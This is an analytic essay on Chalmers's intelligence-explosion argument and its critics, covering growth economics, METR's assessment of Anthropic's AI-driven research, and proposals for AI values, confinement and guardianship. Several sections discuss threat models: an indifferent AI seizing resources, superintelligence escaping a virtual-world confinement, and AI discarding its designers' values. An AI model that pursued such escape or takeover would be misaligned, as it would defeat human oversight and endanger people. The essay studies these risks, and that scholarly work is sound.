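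This reply protects the first premise but makes the third harder to defend. Chalmers expected the later steps to go quickly because machines run on fast hardware. A robot that learns by handling objects and talking to people has to wait for them, however fast it thinks. A simulated environment could run faster, but only with much more computing power. Heylighen had suggested that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off, because values need a rich environment. Chalmers replied that an AI could have a rich environment, but he didn't consider how that environment would affect the pace.

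Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI will never lead to AI++. Ordinary computers can compute no more than Turing machines, idealised devices that follow step-by-step rules, and he argued that a Turing machine can never create a system that exceeds this limit. He added that humans already exceed it, in which case AI could not even match them.

Chalmers had a reply for either level humans might be on. If human brains are at the Turing level, then so are those of mice and apes, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that the most intelligent humans are near the top of that level. If human brains are above it, then nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, and engineers could use them in an artificial system. The theory also limits only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs, so an AI that could manipulate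 the outside world might assemble a machine of a higher class than itself. Chalmers clearly wins this exchange, because Bringsjord's argument works only if a more intelligent system has to belong to a higher class of computer, and hardly anyone uses the word "intelligent" that way.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom were sympathetic to the singularity, but they raised a problem for the argument from evolution. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion. In a large enough universe it will still evolve somewhere, and everyone who wonders how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did. They will see the same thing they would see if it evolved on one suitable planet in ten. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

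Shulman and Bostrom offered two ways to rescue the argument, and Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both. The first is the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten rather than one in a billion, 100 million times as many planets are inhabited, and the assumption favours "evolution is easy" by that factor. The assumption is contentious because it favours crowded universes before any astronomical evidence is considered. The second is parallel evolution. Octopuses became intelligent on a separate branch of the tree of life, whereas the selection effect guarantees success only on our own. This is better evidence, but octopuses are far below the human level, so they reveal little about the last steps towards it.

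The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was far from human level, and that designing a system more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers thought this gap might rule out AI within years and perhaps within decades, but not within centuries. He also denied that self-knowledge was necessary, since people could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy later, or obtain an AI through machine learning or artificial evolution. Later developments support him on this point, since AI companies in the 2020s trained their systems on enormous amounts of data without anything like a complete theory of the mind.

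### McDermott's shrinking series

Drew McDermott objected to the amplification premise, arguing that machines might keep improving forever without getting very far. If each improvement is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of $AI_{n+1}$. A machine counts as $AI_{n+1}$ only if it exceeds $AI_n$ by at least a fixed minimum step, $\delta$, so a series of shrinking steps is not the one in Chalmers's argument.

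The reply is correct, but it settles very little. Suppose human intelligence is 1 and people build a machine at 1.10, so that $\delta$ is 0.10. That machine designs one at 1.15, which designs one at 1.175. The steps keep halving, so the series never reaches 1.20. The definition allows this, but none of the later machines qualifies as $AI_2$, which would have to be at 1.20 or above. There is an $AI_1$ but no $AI_2$, so the second line of Chalmers's induction, that every $AI_n$ leads to an $AI_{n+1}$, is false at the first step.

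McDermott had called the argument "unsound", which would be right if one of its premises were false. Whether each step will occur depends on facts about machines, not on a definition. Chalmers accepted that a critic could question the second line, but said that McDermott's formal point gave no reason to do so.

McDermott also denied that any method of making intelligent systems can be improved indefinitely. Chalmers agreed, but he expected smarter machines to keep inventing new methods. According to Awret, McDermott thought breakthroughs in hardware design are unpredictable. If so, nobody can count on a new method arriving when the old one reaches its limit.

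Chalmers had a fallback argument in case algorithms did reach their limit. Speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++, such as a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would need hundreds of minds, each running that many times faster than ours. But most of the people on the Manhattan Project were building and running plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, and faster thinking would not have sped up the plants by the same factor. The being might do all the project's thinking in a second, but it could not build a bomb in that time.

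Two commentators thought a singularity was more certain than Chalmers did. Frank Tipler derived one from physics, arguing that the universe must end in a collapse that only artificial intelligence could survive and steer. Chalmers left the physics to physicists but pointed out that, for all Tipler had shown, an AI at or below human level might be able to do the steering. Jürgen Schmidhuber thought the abstract debate should stop because his Gödel machines were already on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers asked for evidence that anyone could build a sufficiently powerful Gödel machine within the next century.

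Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. Awret's summary suggests that Aleksander had at least raised it, by arguing that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design, a claim that directly contradicts the thesis. In his reply to Aleksander, Chalmers discussed only the distance to human-level AI and the need for self-knowledge.

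### Whether the conclusion matters

The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises, according to Awret, but thought the conclusion too weak to be significant. Hanson thought that cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, would eventually make people vastly more intelligent without any AI. Chalmers replied that 300 years of the Flynn effect would add 90 IQ points, enough for AI+ at best and far short of AI++.

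Hanson also thought that the gains human communities had made in the past 100,000 years were as large as the gap between a mouse and a human, and that faster growth could produce gains of that size again within centuries. Chalmers could find no argument for such an enormous speed-up. Chalmers has the better case about individual intelligence, but Hanson wanted to measure what people and machines achieve together, and the Flynn effect is a poor guide to that.

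Daniel Dennett's one concrete objection was that any human-devised measure of intelligence will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. His reply defends the importance of the conclusion well, but it helps less with the proportionality thesis, which requires an exact scale.

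Jesse Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, we are probably doomed. Superintelligent beings would run many simulations of worlds like ours, and simulated people would far outnumber everyone else, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and threatened them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, much as scientists now leave programs running overnight and collect the results in the morning. Simulated beings whom nobody is watching are unlikely to escape, so their creators have little reason to destroy them. Both men were guessing about how such creators would behave. Prinz's argument does not challenge Chalmers's premises, because they already allow for defeaters, and destruction by our creators would be one.

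McDermott and Dennett also thought people had more important things to discuss. McDermott's examples were environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, whose future will then depend on them. He notes that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's equations. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence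 doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Rapid growth tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a famous 1960 model it would have become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. This objection damages Bostrom's argument more than that of Chalmers, who allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times the human level, getting there in fifty years takes growth of slightly under 10% a year. Sustaining that rate for fifty years would be unusual, but far short of hyperbolic growth.

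Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to fewer than one in the 2000s. The semiconductor industry kept doubling chip capacity every two years, but only by adding huge amounts of labour and capital, and its research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad doesn't think AI systems doing research would escape this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

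Bottlenecks and physical limits could slow growth too. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it can run at most ten times faster. Mines, factories and power stations take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers would count many of these obstacles as defeaters, which do not refute his premises.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

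The survey's result depends on the scale used to measure improvement, which weakens it as evidence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Chalmers had the same problem in measuring intelligence, and Thorstad does not solve it.

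Thorstad treats the comparison between Turing and an average person as Chalmers's only evidence for the proportionality thesis. He objects that it samples only one moment in the history of computing, and the most favourable one, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. The thesis could have held in Turing's day and still fail over many rounds of self-improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Chalmers also argued that a 10% gain would lead to breakthroughs, but Thorstad dismisses this as a restatement of the thesis. It is a slightly stronger claim, since Chalmers expected the next gain to exceed 10%, but he gave no evidence for it.

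Bostrom's argument gave Thorstad more to examine. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence $I$ and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls as $1/I$, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$ and becomes infinite in a finite time.

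Bostrom supported his claim of falling recalcitrance with the history of computing, assuming that capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad raises a decisive objection to this calculation. He replies that effort was far from constant, as semiconductor figures show, so recalcitrance was rising.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's other reasons into plausible but modest improvements, such as faster hardware or training an AI on the whole Library of Congress, and bare possibilities, such as a single clever insight by one programmer. He may have been too quick to dismiss the value of more data. Training on ever more text greatly improved the language models of the 2020s, but, consistent with his argument, it did not suddenly make any of them superintelligent.

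Thorstad thinks that if the growth claim fails, Bostrom's argument that AI could destroy humanity loses an important support. Slower growth would give people time to react and rival projects time to compete, making it harder for a single machine to take control. His objections show that Chalmers and Bostrom offered too little evidence for rapid growth, but they don't establish how fast AI will improve, which researchers have to measure.

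### The proportionality thesis as an economic condition

The strongest reply to Thorstad's point about ideas is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), although they were not writing about him. The paper describes how progress can accelerate even though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Their model tracks $A$, the efficiency of the algorithms used to train AI. If $A$ doubles, a company can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They use up the easy ideas, as Thorstad argues, but they also produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. The economists measure each effect by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let $\dot A$ be the amount of improvement per year and $C$ the capability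 of the AI. If staff and computing power stay fixed, growth in $A$ accelerates by itself when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find at the rate seen in most industries. The product is the strength of the feedback loop between better algorithms and better AI, which can make up for the loss of easy ideas if it is strong enough.

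A total of 1 is the closest equivalent of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because a 1% gain in efficiency then brings a 1% gain in the improvement made each year. The table compares four constant totals. In each case, efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Total | Growth rate after one year | Time to reach 100 times the starting efficiency |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 99 years |
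| 0.5 | 67% | 18 years |
| 1 | 100% | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 200% | 1.8 years |

With a total of 1.5, efficiency becomes infinite after two years. With a total of 0.5, growth keeps slowing, but efficiency still rises a hundredfold in 18 years. Efficiency isn't the same thing as intelligence, but the example suggests that Chalmers assumed more than he needed to. He allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, and a process with diminishing returns might be enough to get there in that time if it started fast enough.

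Cunningham and colleagues also remove the difficulty about scale that troubled both Chalmers and Thorstad. If someone rescales capability so that every 1% gain becomes a 2% gain, capability responds twice as strongly to efficiency, but research responds half as strongly to capability, so the product of the two responses stays the same. Testing whether growth in efficiency will accelerate therefore doesn't require the right scale of intelligence. The scale still matters for whether capability itself will accelerate.

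### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple every year, which makes it 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.
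- **The response of research effort to capability** is the one they could not measure directly. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

For a rough check, the economists compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is a factor of $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9% per point. The loop would then have a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though the economists think it is getting stronger.

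They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The result depends just as much on how fast algorithms improve, and the published estimates that they list vary widely. Putting those estimates into the same formula changes the threshold:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
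|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. But technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported smaller gains, saying that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. The data are too poor to show whether the condition holds.

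Another way to estimate the missing factor is to multiply the value of greater capability, relative to running more copies of an AI, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Existing studies estimate that relative value at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes its share. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started out tiny.

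The loop might also operate only in a narrow area. Chalmers had worried that an explosion in programming ability might not extend to the abilities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without making comparable progress on most economically valuable work. The acceleration could also be brief. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI improves only one of them, efficiency can at most double before the other process limits further gains. This is Thorstad's bottleneck, and the economists call the result a "growth spurt".

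*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that improvement amplifies itself once an AI system crosses a stability boundary, not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence. The paper also considers delays between research and deployment, and the possibility that research opportunities run out. On this view, Good was wrong to think that a certain level of machine intelligence would be enough for an explosion. Chalmers's labels AI, AI+ and AI++ also mark levels of intelligence, so they don't identify the point at which an explosion would begin.

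### What laboratories report and what outsiders have found

Much of the evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from the companies that build it. In a July 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. In September, Campbell (2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work. The two statements are compatible, since an AI could lead some of the work without being able to replace the staff.

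Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures that Anthropic has published. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic chose what to measure and publish. It also has conflicting incentives, because rapid progress may impress investors but could trigger the company's own safety rules.

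Outside evidence has changed quickly. In 2025, an influential study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data. Its main finding, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

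Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and seeing test results for unreleased models. Using the company's index of benchmarks, METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a broader range of 1.3 to 3. It concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

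This finding is much better evidence about the proportionality thesis than the Turing example, because it concerns what AI contributes to making AI. But it is still a local observation in Thorstad's sense, covering one company for about a year. The thesis requires proportionate gains to continue through many generations, and a single doubling could be a one-off boost from a useful new tool. The finding also does not refute Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, since Anthropic may have doubled its pace by putting far more AI labour into research.

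METR itself cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could make the acceleration larger than estimated. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous work.

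Some Anthropic employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A twelvefold gain over 16 ECI points would just meet Cunningham and colleagues' original threshold. But if research effort had risen twelvefold, it would be surprising that progress only doubled. Faster work on individual tasks probably speeds up research as a whole by much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and computing power.

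METR reached its own conclusions, but readers cannot check most of them. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and Diario Popular reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that the public would have to trust its judgement more than usual. For its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also relied on a nonpublic Anthropic document that included results from the company's internal monitoring. The outside sources also overlap, since Cunningham works at METR.

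Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended the redactions because, he said, the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Researchers could use those figures to test the proportionality thesis properly, but some of the figures could also be part of the roadmap that McCandlish wants to withhold.

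## The article's advice on values and virtual worlds

After making his case for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers considered how people could make it go well. He divided the possible precautions into internal constraints on an AI's makeup, above all its values, and external constraints on its connections to people and the physical world.

He also distinguished between what is good for us and the people we care about and what is good from a neutral standpoint. An end to disease would be good in both senses. Replacing humanity with machines would be bad for us, but someone who thinks a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity might call it an improvement. Chalmers left such questions open, and most of his advice aims to protect human interests.

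Chalmers was unsure whether anyone would be able to impose the constraints. Some would delay AI or make it less powerful, so companies, researchers and armies competing to build it first might ignore them. He mostly set this problem aside. That is a large gap in his advice, because precautions don't protect people from developers who ignore them.

### What a machine should value

The simplest internal constraint is to build an AI that has no goals of its own and only answers questions or carries out set tasks. Chalmers thought such a system might be safer in responsible hands, and a useful first step. But he expected people to create autonomous systems eventually, if only by emulating brains, so he concentrated on values, by which he meant goals, desires and preferences of every kind. He acknowledged that a superintelligence might be too alien for any of these words to fit.

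Human-based AI, meaning an enhanced person or an emulated brain, would start with roughly the values of its human source, though circumstances might change some of them. An emulation that wants to survive, as most people do, might come to care more about emulations than about biological humans. Designers could also tamper with its values or copy one person many times. Human values have faults too, but Chalmers thought these were at least "imperfections that we understand well". This is less reassuring about an emulation with vastly enhanced powers than about an emulation of an ordinary person, because nobody has met a human mind with such powers.

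Chalmers thought nonhuman AI might easily come first, in which case designers would have to choose its values. He suggested it should value human survival and well-being, obey human commands, and care about much of what we care about, such as science, peace and justice. Designers could arrange this in two ways, and both can go wrong. If an AI values the fulfilment of human values, whatever they are, it might succeed by changing our values to ones that are easier to fulfil. If it directly values the same things we do, it might compete with us for them.

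Designers who program an AI directly can write its values into a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the system favours it. If the AI comes from learning or evolution, they can only reward or select the behaviour they like. This produces a system disposed to behave well in the situations they tried, but doesn't guarantee that it has the values they wanted. Developers of the language models of the 2020s relied mainly on training, which is the harder case.

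An AI could be disastrous for people simply by being indifferent to them. Chalmers's example is a powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. People take up land, energy and materials that it could use for science. By its own standards, it loses nothing if people die when it takes these resources, so even a tiny gain for science is reason enough to take them. A system that values all conscious life might not protect humans either, because it could use the same resources to support other minds. Chalmers concluded that in the long run we cannot expect to survive alongside an AI that is indifferent to us. His conclusion requires an AI powerful enough to take what it wants with little effort or risk. One that faced rivals, or that wanted only a limited amount of science, might have reason to leave people alone.

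Good values in the first AI also don't guarantee good values in AI++. Designers can make an AI want to pass its values on, but in an emergency it might need a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. It might also simply make a mistake. Even small risks add up over a long series, such as the 49 generations in the earlier example of 10% gains. If each generation had an independent 99% chance of passing its values on intact, the chance that all 49 would succeed is

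$$0.99^{49} \approx 0.61,$$

and with a 95% chance each time it falls to 0.08. These percentages are only an illustration, and more intelligent systems might become better at preserving their values.

Yudkowsky's solution was provably friendly AI, a system whose designers can prove that it and everything it creates will always have certain benign values. Chalmers thought this ideal worth aiming for, but considered it optimistic to expect the first AI to be provably friendly. He advised people to get the values of the first AI+ systems as nearly right as they could, then let those systems work out how to perpetuate those values.

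He also proposed a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers make the first AIs strongly averse to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. This aversion would in effect be a motivational defeater that designers lift one generation at a time. Chalmers admitted that the method was far from foolproof. It also depends on designers being able to instil values reliably, which is in doubt.

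### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Most of this advice assumes that an AI's intelligence does not limit what values it could have. Chalmers traced that assumption to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reason does not determine what to value, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held instead that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

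If Kant was right that reason leads to morality, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". AI++ would be "supermoral" and presumably benign. But a system that revises its values by reasoning might also discard the values its designers gave it, so people would have less control over the outcome, even if it were better.

Chalmers saw several ways for the hopeful argument to fail. Intelligence might not bring rationality, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and that an intelligent machine could lack. Values might also depend on intelligence without becoming more moral as intelligence increases. His distinction between the two senses of a good outcome suggests another doubt, that a perfectly moral system might conclude that the world would be better, from a neutral standpoint,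 with other beings in our place.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He agreed that engineers could build at least limited systems with goals independent of their reasoning, but he did not think it obvious that every AI would work this way, or that humans do.

Bostrom later named the Humean view of AI the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His best-known illustration, from 2003, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not imply that such a machine is likely.

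In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged the use of this thesis. They argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us and escape our control requires general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If the senses differ, the two claims can't be combined into a valid argument. The demand for consistency is fair, but Chalmers can probably meet it. His restated argument requires only an explosion in some ability, such as programming, and other abilities that increase with it. These could all be instrumental skills, and a machine with enough of them could be dangerous whatever else it lacked.

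Awret thought two contributors to the 2012 symposium held partly Kantian views. Schmidhuber's Gödel machines can rewrite their own values, but Awret noted that they might decide to rid the planet of biological life, so this ability is no reason to expect kindness. Tipler held that AI+ must be honest to do good science. But an AI+ could be honest about experimental results and still be indifferent to people, so Tipler's point supports only a small part of what Kant believed.

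### Shanahan's enlightened machine

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had a more unusual reason for thinking that intelligence might shape values. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he argued that human thought has a built-in flaw, a commitment to a deep division between the self and the world. Anyone who can distinguish how things seem from how they are can go on to wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they experience is an illusion. Shanahan thought this leads to the idea of a self cut off from everything else, and to insoluble puzzles about consciousness and survival. He called someone who has got beyond this way of thinking "post-reflective", and compared the condition to *satori*, or awakening in Zen Buddhism.

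Chalmers argued that humans rarely if ever become post-reflective because evolution made us care about our own survival, a heritage that AIs lack. He imagined a society of AIs that regularly split into copies and merge again, combining as much of their mental lives as possible. They could still investigate the world scientifically, but they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self, so they might become post-reflective much more easily than we could.

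Shanahan saw no reason to expect a post-reflective AI+ to want to reproduce or modify itself. If every AI+ were like this, the intelligence explosion would stop before AI++. Enlightenment would then be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters.

One objection is that this is only one possible mind among many. Yudkowsky had warned that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. Shanahan replied that creative intelligence may require a particular organisation, in which huge numbers of parallel processes work together on a single problem. He thought it natural to describe such a system as conscious and able to suffer, and a reflective being that suffers can aspire to be free of all suffering. On this view, any sufficiently sophisticated mind that understood the post-reflective condition would want to reach it, so a superintelligent paperclip maker might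 be impossible.

Every step of this argument is speculative. Parallel processes might work together without suffering. A being with no attachment to itself might still want paperclips, and its lack of concern for its own survival would not make it care about ours. Shanahan granted that powerful, destructive AIs might get stuck at an earlier stage, and that AI++ might arrive before any awakening. Chalmers found it striking that these superintelligent beings would share the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views that Shanahan himself favored. By the same reasoning, he wrote, AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists". He thought it more likely that they would have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated.

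### The leakproof ideal

Even if designers choose an AI's values carefully, they will want to check the result before giving it free access to our world. An AI with a physical body could compete with people for space and energy, or harm them directly. Chalmers therefore recommended creating nonhuman AI inside a virtual world, where people could watch how it behaves in many situations. In the ideal case, which he called a leakproof singularity in his Summit talk, nothing could get out of the virtual world.

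But Chalmers thought that a truly leakproof singularity was impossible, or at least pointless. People can find out whether an AI is benign only by observing it, and observing it lets information from its world into ours, where it affects what the observers believe and do.

The observers also decide whether to give the AIs more access, so the barrier is only as reliable as their judgement. Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information about us from leaking in, and he advised against communicating with the AIs. This isolation could not be complete, because people would have designed the AIs' world and the AIs could learn something about us from its design. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed.

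Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, since this conclusion depends on the enormous abilities of AI++. He thought it reasonable to hope that people could observe AI and the first AI+ systems for at least a while without handing over control. He considered starting in a virtual world almost certainly safer than starting with physical robots. If the systems turned out well, people could lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the AIs bodies in our world and access to their own code.

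The method has drawbacks. The host computer limits how fast and how capable the AIs can be, and simulating an entire physical world takes enormous computing power. A design that needs less computing power simulates a simple physics and runs the minds as separate programs, much as existing virtual worlds do. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would find no brains, and Chalmers expected them to become Cartesian dualists. They would also find it hard to improve themselves unless designers gave them special access to their own processes. Chalmers thought this limit might be a good thing, because people could study early systems without worrying about starting an intelligence explosion.

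According to Awret, Heylighen objected that confinement would greatly reduce an AI's capacity. Confinement also weakens the test, which is a more serious problem for Chalmers's purposes. An AI that has never heard of humans can't show how it would treat them, and good behaviour towards its simulated neighbours is only indirect evidence. Awret called Roman Yampolskiy's commentary on confining AI a detailed and well-reasoned analysis.

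### Law, or a guardian

Hanson thought that people should worry less about what machines value and more about whether they obey the law. He argued this in a blog post in October 2009, the month of the Summit at which he and Chalmers both spoke. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his central comparison, to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who respect their property. If robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings even though they no longer ran the world.

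In his 2012 commentary, Hanson compared the conflict between humans and machines to ordinary conflicts between generations. Older people want to keep some power and see their loyalties survive, and he proposed that they do this by paying younger generations, including machines, through enforceable contracts. He thought our successors would hesitate to break such contracts because doing so might undermine the contract law their own society depended on.

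Chalmers had already answered the blog post in a footnote, arguing that a system much more powerful than us, with very different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. In 2012, he added that humans might have too little to offer in payment, and pointed to what has happened when one human society invaded another. That comparison damages Hanson's proposal because it shows that a legal order can work well for its members and exclude everyone else. Colonists often upheld contracts among themselves while breaking treaties with the people whose land they took. Contracts look more useful in an early period, when people still own most of what the machines need. Chalmers concluded that even Hanson's approach would work only if the machines had suitable values.

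In an essay, Goertzel proposed a powerful but limited AI with the explicit goal of keeping things on the planet under control while people worked out how to create a good singularity. His commentary for the symposium, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents this "AI Nanny" as a plausible example of a motivational defeater. The AI would have surveillance powers, and it might prevent a singularity forever instead of only delaying it.

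Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that the Nanny would arrive in time. A safe guardian is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time someone built one, others would probably have a more intelligent AI without its restraints. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could ruin it. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports another objection, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any AI friendly, the same problems the Nanny is meant to give people time to solve.

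### The seven maxims and their sources

In a footnote, Chalmers condensed his advice into seven maxims:

1. Build human-based AI first, if possible.
2. Otherwise, give AI human-friendly values.
3. Make the first AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Go slow.
5. Create AI in virtual worlds.
6. Allow no red pills.
7. Minimise input.

The last four maxims are his rules from the Summit, as recorded by Wood, with "no external input" softened to "minimize input". The first three, which concern the AI's own nature, are new. Some fit poorly with the older rules. An emulated person already knows a lot about people, so minimising input achieves little, and a nonhuman AI can hardly learn to care about human well-being without learning about humans. The companies that built the language models of the 2020s ignored the seventh maxim almost completely by training their systems on vast amounts of human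 writing.

The article's citations show that Chalmers took much of this advice from the singularitarians. He recommended the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* both on machine values and alongside his own maxims, noting that its maxims were more specific and assumed a particular goal-based design. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea of provably friendly AI and cited his experiments on confinement. For the social and legal problems of emulations, he cited a 1994 article by Hanson in *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine. In 2012, however, Chalmers acknowledged that the idea of confining a program had a precedent outside singularitarian writing, in Butler Lampson's 1973 "confinement problem" in computer security.

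Academic work on machine ethics plays a much smaller part. Chalmers cited a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders on the morality of artificial agents, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines*, but only as further reading. He took the dispute between Hume and Kant from moral philosophy, and knew it well enough to use it without listing a work by either man in his bibliography. He remarked that discussions of AI commonly assumed Hume was right. He treated that as an open question, a contribution that a philosopher was well placed to make. The virtual world whose inhabitants become dualists came from a note he wrote in 1990.

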